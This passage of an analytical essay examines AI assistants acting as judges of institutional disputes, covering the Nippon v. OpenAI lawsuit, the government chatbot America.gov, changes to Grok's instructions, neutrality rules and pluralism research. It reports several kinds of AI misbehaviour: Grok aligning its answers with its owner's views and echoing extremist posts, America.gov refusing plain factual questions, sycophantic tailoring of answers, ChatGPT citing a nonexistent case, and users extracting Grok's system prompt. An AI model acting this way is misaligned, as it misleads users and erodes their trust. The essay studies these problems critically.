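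In February 2025, the court ruled that Dela Torre's "second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit", according to Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial*. She had filed 21 motions, a subpoena, and eight notices and statements in that case with ChatGPT's help, according to the complaint, as reported in ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. She then brought a second suit and, by the Daily Journal's count, filed another 44 motions and other requests in it, plus 14 requests for judicial notice (which ask a court to accept a fact without proof). One filing cited a case that Nippon says does not exist.

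Nippon sued OpenAI in March 2026, accusing it of interfering with the settlement, abusing the legal process and practising law without a licence. It wants $10.3 million in damages and an order barring OpenAI from giving legal assistance in Illinois. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is a tool, not a "person", and so is "incapable of practicing law" (Brown, *Chatbots Open a Legal Can of Worms Over Liability, Ethics and Procedure*, 2026). It also argued that users are responsible for misuse (Law360, *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al*, 2026). Nippon answered that a company is responsible for the tools it makes. In October 2026, the two sides were still arguing over OpenAI's motion to dismiss the case.

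If Nippon's account is right, ChatGPT wrongly told Dela Torre that she had grounds to continue, possibly because her question invited sympathy. The court rejected her motion, so the settlement stood. The harm was that Nippon and the courts had to keep dealing with a closed dispute.

Brown reports that two doctoral students studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases and found that people representing themselves brought nearly 17% of non-prisoner cases in 2025, up from an average of 11%. The volume of filings within cases rose by 158% from the period before AI. Software detected AI-generated text in more than 18% of the 2026 material, which Brown describes as civil cases and Kalish as filings by self-represented litigants. One judge told *The New York Times* that the problem was "an existential threat to the federal courts".

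These numbers measure the courts' workload, and some of the extra cases may be good ones that people couldn't previously afford to bring. OpenAI makes this point in arguing that ChatGPT "advances access to justice". To weigh the gain against the loss, we would need to know how many of the new filings succeeded and how many tried to reopen disputes a court had already closed. The case for easier scrutiny is strongest when an institution can readily correct itself, as when an agency recalculates a pension, and weakest when people have relied on a dispute being over, as both sides of a settlement do.

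### One way of knowing, or many partisan ones

A shared assistant can also affect what people count as evidence. *Epistemic Subordination* (Abiri and Towfigh, 2026) argues that generative AI makes the majority's way of knowing the default and treats every other way as a deviation from it. Models learn from an internet dominated by the majority's languages and assumptions. Training compresses this material into billions of parameters that nobody can separate or trace back to a source. Companies later adjust the model's output, but in Abiri and Towfigh's view this doesn't change the knowledge encoded in it. A minority school can choose its own books, but few minorities have enough money or text to train a large model of their own.

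A court might reject a community's land claim because the community has no written deeds, only an oral history of who farmed where. An assistant that learned mostly from written records and the scholarship built on them might find the ruling obviously sound, and could say so without criticizing oral history or even mentioning it. If millions of people got that answer, the community's main argument could drop out of the public debate.

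Evidence from news questions makes part of this plausible. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that six chatbots from four companies answered 79% of Hindi questions correctly, compared with 89–91% in five other languages. The chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet, and similar wrong answers recurred across all four companies' products. For example, a BBC Hindi article put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but models relied on English-language sources that put the figure at 10–12%.

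However, most of these errors came from searching for the wrong documents, which developers can fix without retraining the model. That counts against Abiri and Towfigh's claim that the harm arises in training and cannot be corrected later. They also cite work on a general model that draws on smaller models built for particular communities, which suggests that minorities may not have to train a large model from scratch. Their argument is most convincing for disputes about which evidence or values should count. A second way of knowing is much less useful for checking whether the agency added up its price data correctly.

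The effect would also vary between countries. *Digital Platforms and Epistemic Authority*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, describes the power of online platforms over belief as relative to that of states, experts and the public. Facebook had great power in Myanmar, where users had few other sources, while platforms have little in China, where the state dominates. By the same reasoning, an assistant with a modest share of users in a country with a weak press could have more influence than a popular assistant in a country where people trust newspapers and courts.

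The opposite worry is that each political camp will have its own assistant, and people will no longer agree even on basic facts. Chatbots already draw on different material. In the test by Suzgun and colleagues, Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude in none, partly because the BBC restricts AI companies' access to its pages. But different sources needn't produce different verdicts, and most of the chatbots tested got over 90% of the questions right.

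Partisan assistants might also divide people less than expected. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) describes two experiments in which 705 Americans discussed headlines with chatbots that did or didn't share their politics. Both kinds of chatbot reduced trust in false headlines and increased it in true ones. Political alignment made a small difference, and only for true headlines that were far from the participant's own politics. But people also changed their minds when the chatbot's fact-check was wrong or inconclusive, so a partisan assistant that misled its users could probably persuade them. Some participants were also assigned chatbots from the other side, which many people would never choose to consult.

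The jury theorem implies that the majority can be right even when most people follow partisan assistants. Suppose two assistants always contradict each other and each has 40% of the public as followers, while the remaining 20% decide alone with a 60% chance of being right. In each dispute one of the assistants is right, so 52% of people reach the right answer. But if either assistant leads the other by more than four percentage points, the majority follows it whether or not it is right. Even when the two are balanced, 48% of the public is wrong, and most of those people follow an assistant that keeps telling them they are right. The theorem concerns only whether the majority is right, but people who have to live under a court's ruling also need some way to agree on what happened.

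Consulting the same assistant wouldn't guarantee that agreement. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught language models invented facts and then trained them on updated versions. The models gave the new answer to open questions, but when asked to confirm each version, they often said yes to both. An assistant with this flaw could tell one user that the CDC rules out a link between vaccines and autism and tell another that it doesn't, and both users could post their answers as proof.

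## Who decides what an assistant may say, and by what right

When many people rely on one assistant for verdicts, whoever writes its instructions can change the answer they all get. xAI, the company Elon Musk founded, writes Grok's instructions, and the US government writes America.gov's. Better instructions might make the verdicts more accurate, but accuracy alone doesn't give anyone the right to write the instructions.

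### When power is legitimate

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* (Lazar, 2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar defines power as the ability to shape the prospects, options or attitudes, including beliefs, of people who can't do the same in return. He argues that computing lets fewer people exercise more power. One of his examples is COMPAS, software that US courts use when deciding whom to detain before trial. The head of the company behind it could tell the engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness, which could affect bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions. Previously, nobody could do this without going through legislatures or courts.

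Lazar thinks such power is normally permissible only if it meets three conditions. It must serve justified ends. Its holders must follow proper procedures, which means they use no more power than they need, apply rules that everyone can know in advance, treat like cases alike, and answer to people who can challenge and ultimately replace them. They must also have authority, which Lazar thinks they get when the people subject to the power authorise it, typically by democratic means. He uses "legitimacy" only for the second condition, but what he calls "authority" is closer to the ordinary idea of legitimacy as a right to exercise power.

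Lazar argues that using power wisely is not enough to earn the right to it, though some philosophers think it is. A company whose assistant judged every court ruling correctly would still be shaping the beliefs of people who never gave it that job. Authorisation, he argues, restores some equality between those who hold power and those subject to it, and gives a community some control over the structures that form its opinions. He allows that the moral stakes can sometimes override the lack of authority, for instance when authorised officials are about to do something terrible and nobody can stop them within the rules, but a dispute over an inflation figure is far less serious.

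Lazar also requires publicity, meaning that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to tell whether the powerful are meeting the standards of procedure and authority. He thinks a state could hardly count as legitimate if its citizens could never find out whether it was following its own rules, even if it always used its power well, because nobody could hold it to account. A feeling of understanding doesn't meet this requirement, so an assistant's explanation of why it refused a question wouldn't either, since it may not give the real cause.

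### Whether answering a question is an exercise of power

Lazar's definition of power doesn't require force. It can therefore apply to AI companies despite their possible objections that nobody has to ask ChatGPT anything, that a user who dislikes the answer can ask Claude, and that neither can fine anyone. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2024) counts ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini among the "algorithmic intermediaries" that actively shape the relations between people they connect. It also argues that a person's relation with a bot is, so far, really a relation with the people who steer the company or deploy the bot. On that view, the power belongs to those people and not to the assistant.

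Users can protect themselves by switching assistants only if they notice a reason to switch. Suppose a company tells its assistant to describe court rulings more favourably, and this changes the opinion of one user in a hundred. With ten million users, 100,000 people would think differently about the courts, though nobody would see anything odd in their own conversation. Switching doesn't protect the people an assistant's verdict is about. When ChatGPT and Grok wrongly said that Gavin Newsom's photographs of sleeping troops were taken in Afghanistan, he couldn't undo the damage by using a different assistant.

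A harder version of the objection is that newspapers and encyclopaedias also shape beliefs, yet hardly anyone thinks their editors need a public vote. Lazar himself exempts decisions that are rightly a person's own, such as whether to give certain gifts, and a company might say its answers are in the same category. That seems right when an assistant offers one opinion among many. But a newspaper's rivals can read and criticise the same page its subscribers see, while most conversations with assistants are private and differ from user to user. So the comparison supports letting a company run an assistant without an election, but not letting it keep the assistant's rules secret. How much more authorisation the company needs probably depends on how close its assistant is to being a default arbiter, and for most of the public no assistant is very close yet.

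### America.gov

The US government launched its America.gov chatbot on 29 September 2026 as part of a site meant to turn "29,000 websites into one" (Scribner, 2026, *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website*). *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that when asked that day about widespread fraud in the 2020 election, the chatbot answered that official federal assessments "did not find fraud at a scale that changed the outcome". President Trump has long claimed the opposite. The chatbot also told reporters that the Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice and that federal climate pages attribute recent warming largely to human emissions. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator, shared its answer about the election as "a straight answer from someone in the Trump administration".

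*Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reports that the chatbot's answers began to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch. It replied that it couldn't answer "political questions", and gave the same reply when asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies. On 30 September, it answered the question about election fraud with "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections". Yet that same day it contradicted the president's claim that the country had suffered its "worst inflation" ever under Joe Biden, citing the consumer price index.

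Lotz (2026) reports in *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6* that when Axios staff compared screens on 30 September, only some had got refusals. At about 9:15 a.m., Lotz asked who had won in 2020 and got a refusal, as did an editor in New Jersey. A colleague in Arkansas got the result, 306 electoral votes to 232. In Florida the response seemed to depend on the wording of the question. By the time Lotz published that afternoon, the chatbot was again answering that Biden won and that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii, a fact it had declined to confirm that morning.

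The cause of the refusals can only be inferred. Fortune blamed the White House in its headline on Weissert's story, but The Straits Times reported that it was unclear whether the administration had changed the settings. The White House promised only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, didn't immediately answer Axios's questions about the chatbot's guardrails.

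David Nesting, a former federal technology official, offered Lotz some innocent explanations. A question that is almost "too political" for a model might get an answer one time and a refusal the next. The service runs on both Google's Gemini and Grok, which may have different thresholds. America.gov also stores some answers for up to two hours, so it can keep showing an old answer after a change. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads an organisation that evaluates AI, agreed that chance could be responsible, but said the guardrails might also be steering answers towards what the president or his party wants.

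The timing makes a deliberate change plausible, since the refusals started just as embarrassing answers were circulating. Their similar wording also suggests that the chatbot had an instruction about political commentary. But that instruction could have been there from the start, with the models applying it erratically. The return of the answers fits either a second change or continued inconsistency. A few screenshots can't narrow this down, but reporters could have done so by sending the identical question many times an hour from several places.

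An elected government has a better claim to authority than any company, and running an information service is a normal government function. A government could also reasonably bar its chatbot from political commentary, but it would have to apply that rule consistently. Federal records include both the 2020 electoral vote and the price index, so a chatbot that will report only one of them isn't following a rule of "official information only". The authority to run the service also doesn't obviously include the authority to decide, through private instructions, which of the president's claims the chatbot may contradict.

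Whatever the cause, America.gov failed the publicity requirement. Several reporters at one news organisation compared its answers and couldn't tell whether anyone had interfered with them. When Axios asked the chatbot, it replied that it couldn't share its internal instructions.

The government seems to have given no official explanation, and it is extending the system. In October the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal civil service, launched a test version of a chatbot for workforce data and plans to integrate it with America.gov, according to FedScoop's *OPM launches beta AI chatbot for federal workforce data* (2026). Lotz reports that the next version of America.gov, due in early 2027, will let people complete forms and applications, such as enrolling in Medicare. An unexplained refusal could then do someone more harm than withholding an answer about 2020.

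### The changes to Grok

Musk's company, xAI, has explained its changes more often than the government has, though usually after users noticed them. In February 2025, users got Grok to reveal its instructions, which included one to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had added it without asking and that the company had reversed it. On 14 May, Grok started raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI blamed an unauthorised change that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It promised to publish the instructions, stop employees from changing them without review, and monitor Grok's replies around the clock.

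Publishing Grok's instructions soon proved useful, because in July outsiders could see that xAI had told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler on X, and xAI removed the line. But in its fuller explanation, xAI blamed a code update that had been live for about 16 hours and had made Grok echo the posts of X users, including extremist ones. If that is right, people reading the published instructions couldn't see everything that shaped Grok's replies.

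Later that month, xAI acknowledged that its new model, Grok 4, sometimes looked up what Musk or the company had said about a contested topic before answering. xAI said the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and tried to align itself with its maker. An owner's views can evidently influence an assistant's verdicts even when nobody orders it. xAI changed the model's instructions to prevent the behavior.

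Musk has also intervened openly. When Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, Musk apologised on X for the answer and promised to fix it, and Grok then began to name low birth rates. The question is evaluative, so he can't defend the change as correcting a factual error. The change also didn't break any rule that xAI had announced. The review procedure from May usefully restrains employees who want to push a political line, but Musk can still push one. Lazar's second condition requires the rules to bind the most powerful person too.

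### What companies' published rules leave open

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a long document about how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, asks for something like the reticence of a civil servant. On contested political questions, Claude should by default give balanced information, use neutral terms where it can and avoid volunteering opinions, but it should still state the facts plainly when the evidence is clear. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024 and revised several times since, tells the company's models not to steer users towards an agenda. They should take an objective point of view, describe the significant positions fairly and give more attention to those with better evidence.

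If a user asked whether the president was right to dismiss the statistics chief, both documents would have the assistant report the facts and arguments and let the user judge. The documents differ more in method. OpenAI ranks its own rules above developers' instructions, and those above users' wishes, and it includes many sample answers. Anthropic mostly explains its reasons and relies on Claude's judgement. An outsider can compare an answer with a sample more easily than with a general explanation, though an explanation may help more in a dispute that nobody foresaw.

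Under either document, someone or something must first decide whether a question is contested. When the CDC rewrote its page on vaccines and autism, it publicly disagreed with most of the world's scientists. If official disagreement makes a question contested, an assistant should then have started giving both sides, but if only the evidence counts, it should have kept saying that vaccines don't cause autism. The second reading fits both documents better, because both tie balance to evidence. But no document can classify every dispute in advance, so the assistant must decide in each conversation, and that decision may matter more than the rules about tone.

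Publishing a rule also doesn't show that the model follows it. Neither company releases its full training data or all the judgements used to reward and penalise answers during training. Anthropic also gives Claude more specific guidelines, which the constitution doesn't set out in full. It publishes the standing instructions for its Claude apps, while OpenAI has generally kept ChatGPT's private. Businesses that build products on either company's models can change many of the defaults, and their customers may never see the changes.

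OpenAI's separate election rules are clearer, but they limit what candidates can do with ChatGPT. In *Election information and safeguards in 2026*, the company bans political ads from its platform and prohibits campaigns from using its products to spread messages at scale. If a voter asks whether a court wrongly removed a candidate from the ballot, ChatGPT's answer still depends on the Model Spec.

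### Neutrality as a condition of federal contracts

Elected officials could set the rules themselves, which would supply some of the authority that companies lack. The US government has begun to do this as a customer. In July 2025 Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), that limits which language models agencies may buy. According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), the order states that officials should be wary of regulating how privately sold AI models work, so it doesn't cover the products that ordinary users choose.

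In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget required agencies to include two principles in contracts for language models (*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, 2025). "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers don't intentionally build partisan judgements into the output, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

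Every seller must provide an acceptable use policy, a summary of how its model works and performs, guidance for users, and a way to report outputs that break the principles. An agency that wants more can ask for the system prompt (the standing instructions behind every conversation), what the filters block, and the results of tests for bias. One such test uses pairs of prompts that differ only in their politics, for example with a Democratic governor in one and a Republican governor in the other. According to the guidance, chatbots for the public may need this extra scrutiny, but it isn't required. National security systems are exempt from the guidance.

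Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a May letter to its contracting officers, shows how contracts work under the guidance. The department can demand corrections, withhold payment, suspend parts of a system and eventually terminate the contract. GSA published a draft clause for its own contracts on 6 March and a revision on 17 June (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). The revision kept the principles, and GSA took written comments until 3 August (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026).

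There is a good case for these rules as public accountability. Taxpayers pay for the systems, an elected government set the conditions in writing, and a federal buyer can obtain instructions and test results that ordinary customers don't see. If xAI changed Grok's instructions again, people using it on X would have no right to advance notice, but the Energy Department's clause would require written notice before any material change likely to affect accuracy or neutrality, at least for a version the department had bought.

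But the sellers disclose all this to the agency, and the rules don't require the agency to pass it on. Lazar's publicity requirement concerns the whole political community, so a government that can inspect a model in private has more control over it without being more accountable for it. The inspection may also be weak. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticises the guidance because it lets sellers evaluate themselves and gives existing contracts little scrutiny.

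America.gov also exposes a gap in the contract terms, which bind the seller. If government staff had added an instruction to refuse questions about past elections, the clauses would give nobody outside the government a way to find out. Yet a plain reading of "truth-seeking" would count that refusal as a breach, because who won in 2020 is a factual question.

The budget office's neutrality principle prohibits intentional partisan judgements, but under the Energy Department's version, default answers must not "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". A truthful answer about the 2020 election disadvantages the viewpoint that Trump won it. The contractor could defend the answer under the other principle, but the department's clause doesn't rank the two principles, and the government decides whether the contractor has complied. A cautious company might conclude that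 it is safest for its chatbot to decline such questions, even if no official asks for that.

The government has also indicated that it worries most about bias in favour of diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The July order calls DEI one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies, and GSA's March draft listed it as an "ideological dogma" that systems may not favour, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). If someone asks an assistant whether a court was right to strike down a university's diversity programme, a company that wants federal business now has a financial reason to worry more about an answer that wrongly favours the programme than about one that wrongly favours the court.

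Defenders can reply that the pressure only corrects chatbots that already leaned left. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* accepts that chatbots have historically skewed liberal but warns that political pressure to make them more conservative would also undermine trust. There is little evidence so far on how the rules have affected chatbots' answers. A company could build a separate version for the government or, if that is too expensive, change the product everyone uses. Researchers could check which happened by asking the federal and consumer versions of a model the same questions about institutions.

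On balance, the disclosure rules are worth keeping, but agencies shouldn't judge neutrality themselves. The government is a party to many of these disputes, and it shouldn't be able to withhold payment because it dislikes a verdict about itself. An inspector or court independent of the agency could decide whether a contractor had broken the clause. For chatbots that serve the public, the agency could also publish its instructions to them and a dated record of changes. Anyone could have seen from such a record what happened to America.gov on its first day.

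### Asking the public

Companies have also asked the public directly. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for an AI model and vote on one another's proposals. They cast more than 38,000 votes on 1,127 statements. The organisers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, then trained one model on it and another, for comparison, on rules that Anthropic had written.

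About half of the ideas in the two sets of rules overlapped, and the public's version emphasized objectivity and impartiality more. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less bias on a standard test of social stereotypes, but the two models reflected similar political opinions. So people without technical training can write rules that produce a usable model.

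However, the method works less well for disputes about institutions, because it selects statements on which people with different views agree. Participants split on whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights, so principles like that didn't make it into the constitution. But an assistant would need such principles to judge whether, say, a lockdown was justified. Nearly everyone can support the principle "be impartial" and still disagree about whether a particular verdict is impartial.

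In 2025, OpenAI asked over 1,000 people in a range of countries to rank possible answers to sensitive questions, and compared their rankings with what its Model Spec implied. The rankings mostly agreed with the Spec. Where they didn't, OpenAI adopted some changes to the Spec and declined or postponed others.

In both trials the company chose the questions, recruited the participants and decided what to do with the results. This kind of consultation can make rules better informed, but in Lazar's terms it falls short of authorisation, because the public could neither insist on a result nor remove the people who ignored it. A thousand volunteers also can't authorise anything on behalf of the many millions who use these assistants. A company could go further by committing in advance to adopt whatever a representative panel decided within stated limits, and by letting a later panel reverse the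 decision. Doing so would mean giving up some control over its product, which may explain why neither company has offered it so far.

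## Whether one answer can satisfy opposing sides

Some researchers have tried to define an impartial answer by specifying how it should treat a range of views, and others by asking people on each side what they think of it.

### Presenting, adopting or matching people's views

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if someone can verify it conclusively, or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. It is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree.

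A model shows Overton pluralism if it presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. A model shows steerable pluralism if it faithfully adopts whichever perspective it is given, and distributional pluralism if it gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population do.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates three kinds of pluralism with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton-pluralistic answer would cover expanding them broadly, expanding them with exemptions, and leaving them as they are. A steerable model told to put people with limited mobility first would reason from that priority. If residents split 50–30–20 among the options, a distributional model would give the three answers in those proportions over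 many conversations.

Matching the spread of a population's views is useful for simulating a survey but makes little sense for verdicts. If 60% of the public thought a court had erred, the assistant would tell six users in ten that it had and the other four that it hadn't, and none would learn that there was another view. A good overall match can also hide large errors. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still gets the overall 50% right.

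It is reasonable for an assistant to adapt to a user who asks it to, for example by giving the best case against a ruling from a civil libertarian's point of view. It is riskier for the assistant to guess the user's outlook and adapt to that. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found that models covered fewer viewpoints once a user's belief was known. On a factual claim, adapting the verdict to the user's outlook is sycophancy. Someone who distrusts the CDC should get the same conclusion about vaccines and autism as someone who trusts it, though the assistant might sensibly cite different sources.

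The remaining option is to present the range of views, which training already seems to encourage. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that alignment training shifts models towards longer responses that combine several of the answers the model would have given separately before that training.

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of the range of views such responses cover, using 60 questions and eight models. Its 1,208 American participants wrote down their own views, voted on other people's statements, and rated how well each model's response represented their perspective. The researchers grouped people by their votes and counted a viewpoint as covered if its holders gave an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. A model's OvertonScore is the share of viewpoints it covers, averaged over the questions.

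On gun control, for instance, participants held six viewpoints. A response that covered only the call for stricter laws (held by about 61% of participants) and a mixed position (5%) would score 2/6, or 0.33. If each viewpoint were weighted by the share of participants who held it, the same response would score 0.66.

The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41. Even someone who read all eight responses to every question would have found only 69% of the viewpoints. The models date from early 2025, so current ones may do better. The standard is also demanding, because people may not feel represented by a passing mention of their view. But covering every viewpoint isn't obviously the right goal, since adding one never lowers the score, however long the response gets or however poor the viewpoint is.

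### Why neutrality comes in degrees

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no answer can avoid favouring some political viewpoint. A moderate answer still takes a political position, and saying nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, which not everyone shares. Neutrality is also technically difficult because people with political views write the training text and rate the answers, and a model that was neutral on average could still give some slanted answers.

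Joseph Raz, whose theory of authority the argument for deference borrows, also wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways for developers to approximate it instead of giving up. The table applies them to whether the president was right to dismiss the statistics chief.

| Approach | What the assistant or its maker would do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
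| Refusal | Decline to answer | The user learns nothing |
| Avoidance | Describe the bureau's work instead | The choice of facts can still hint at a view |
| Reasonable pluralism | Present the reasonable views | Weak views can look as good as strong ones |
| Output transparency | Take a side and label the answer as slanted | The answer can still sway people |
| Uniform neutrality | Treat all users, and presidents of both parties, alike | The same slant may reach everyone |
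| Reflective neutrality | Mirror the user's politics | It can entrench the user's biases |
| System transparency | Publish the assistant's known leanings | Disclosure doesn't remove them |
| Neutrality through diversity | Let assistants with different leanings compete | Users get contradictory answers |

The impossibility argument is convincing against anyone who promises a value-free answer, but it doesn't show that every answer is equally slanted. America.gov refused to say who won the 2020 election on a day when it would discuss inflation under Biden. Answering both questions by the same rule would have been more neutral. But the eight approaches don't provide a common scale for comparing two answers that both try to be fair.

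### Maximum equal approval

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, propose such a scale. Suppose two groups take opposite sides on an issue, and let *s*₁(*y*) and *s*₂(*y*) be their approval of an answer *y*. The answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer would please one group more without pleasing the other less. Maximum equal approval is the point on that frontier where the two groups' approval is closest:

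*y*\* = arg min |*s*₁(*y*) − *s*₂(*y*)|, for *y* on the Pareto frontier

Here "arg min" means the answer with the smallest gap. In theory the gap can be zero. Small changes in wording shift approval slightly, so the frontier should be close to a continuous line along which one group's approval falls as the other's rises. If some answers on the line get more approval from one group and some get more from the other, the line must cross the point of equal approval exactly once. In practice researchers can test only a few answers, so they pick the one on the observed frontier with the smallest gap.

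Stray and colleagues defend the equal weighting with John Rawls's idea that people should choose rules without knowing which side they will be on. They also argue, based on research on mediating conflicts, that the purpose of neutrality is to keep both sides trusting the same source. The method therefore measures perceived legitimacy, not accuracy or anyone's right to act as an arbiter.

To test the idea, the researchers chose 20 issues that divide Americans, including abortion, deportation and labour unions. For each issue, they adapted ten questions, mostly from Reddit posts, that ranged from neutral to strongly loaded. Five models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick) answered each question with minimal instructions. For each question, GPT also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced answer, which gave the two sides paragraphs of equal length and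 ended by acknowledging the trade-offs. This produced 1,600 answers of about 150 words each.

The 7,434 participants stated their own position on four issues and read one randomly chosen answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. They rated it on seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response", which produced 208,152 ratings in a dataset called PARETO. Strong disagreement counts as 0, a neutral rating as 0.5, agreement as 0.75 and strong agreement as 1. These are some of the average approval scores across the 20 issues:

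| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| GPT, written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 |

If these four answers were the only options, Grok's default would be off the frontier, because both sides prefer GPT's balanced answer, and the other three would be on it. GPT's default pleases liberals slightly more than the balanced answer does (0.72 against 0.69) but conservatives much less, and the conservative answer does the reverse. Of the three, the balanced answer has by far the smallest gap between the two sides' approval, so it is the point of maximum equal approval.

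Grok's gap is just as small, but a small gap is a poor test on its own because both sides can like an answer equally little. Opposite leanings also cancel out in Grok's average, since its answers pleased liberals more on abortion and conservatives more on deportation. When the researchers applied their definition to each issue separately, the balanced answer came out best on 60% of issues and the runner-up on 15%. On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides.

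Both sides still approved less of the balanced answer than of one written for them. Conservatives' average approval fell from 0.74 to 0.68 and liberals' from 0.75 to 0.69, a drop of about 8% in each case. Some issues produced much larger drops, such as 26% among conservatives on abortion and 14% among liberals on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people's disapproval of including the other side at all. One participant wrote about school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

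These results are encouraging, but participants approved of the balanced answer only mildly, since a score of 0.68 is a little short of "agree". They were also judging replies to somebody else's question. A person arguing about abortion might be less patient with the paragraph giving the other side's view, and approval was lower when the question was loaded.

### When the dispute is about facts or law

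Stray and colleagues chose issues that depend on values, such as whether to tax carbon, and left out factual questions, such as whether the climate is changing. Many disputes over whether an institution erred are factual or legal, and in those the answer most acceptable to both sides may not be the true one.

Suppose the president understates inflation and an assistant can give one of two answers. A plain statement that the figure is wrong scores 0.85 with the president's opponents and 0.45 with supporters. A vague remark that economists measure inflation in different ways scores 0.62 with both. Each group prefers a different answer, so both answers are on the frontier, and maximum equal approval selects the vague one. (The scores are invented, but nothing in the definition rules them out.)

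This is false balance, which means presenting a weak position as if it were about as good as a strong one. Choosing which positions to include can lead to the same mistake. Stray and colleagues suggest that if an answer has room for *k* positions, it should represent any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population. With room for five, a belief shared by a fifth of the public would qualify, however bad the evidence for it. Sorensen and colleagues' definition of a reasonable answer has a similar problem. Anyone can verify that Biden won in 2020, so "Biden won" is correct, but enough people disagree that "Trump won" could count as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues recognise the danger of false balance and suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has.

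Stray and colleagues reply that few controversies are purely factual, because people also disagree about which sources and methods to trust. They also hypothesise that maximum equal approval will make answers more accurate. Each side would object to misleading arguments from the other, so answers that both sides accept should be fairly accurate.

The mechanism requires people to recognise misleading arguments, which is hard when the claim is about how a price index works. X's Community Notes already relies on this kind of agreement, but it is slow and leaves most posts that people question without a note. An assistant has to answer at once, and if it needed approval from both sides, the easiest way to get it might often be to say little.

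PARETO offers only weak evidence on whether balanced answers strike people as falsely balanced. Among people who strongly disliked the answer they read, 10% of those given a balanced answer complained of false balance, compared with 6% of those given a default answer. But few people disliked the balanced answers that much, so the 10% represents only about 15 comments, and the study covered issues where balance is easiest to defend.

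A proper test would use claims whose truth researchers had established without relying on the institution in dispute, and the truth would have to count against each side about equally often. For each claim, people on both sides would rate several answers of the same length: a blunt correct one, a correct one that cites sources the losing side trusts, an evenly divided one, and a persuasive wrong one. They would also report their beliefs before and after reading the answers. If the hypothesis is right, a correct answer would usually achieve maximum equal approval and bring both sides closer to the truth. If the evenly divided answer usually achieved maximum equal approval, the method would be unsafe for factual claims. Giving half of the participants the evidence beforehand would show whether people penalise misleading answers only when they know enough to spot them.

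The way an assistant explains a correct answer could affect whether opposing sides accept it. In Feroz and Kunst (2026), *Can AI Debias the News?*, a language model rewrote opinion headlines from the liberal broadcaster MSNBC. Replacing emotive words with milder ones had no effect on the 179 Republicans in the first experiment. In the second, the model reframed the issue itself, and conservatives found the headlines more trustworthy and more complete, while liberals didn't react against them. So an assistant could probably make an unwelcome verdict easier to accept, though that will take more than milder wording. But the conservatives' trust rose without any new evidence, so the same technique could also make a wrong verdict easier to accept.

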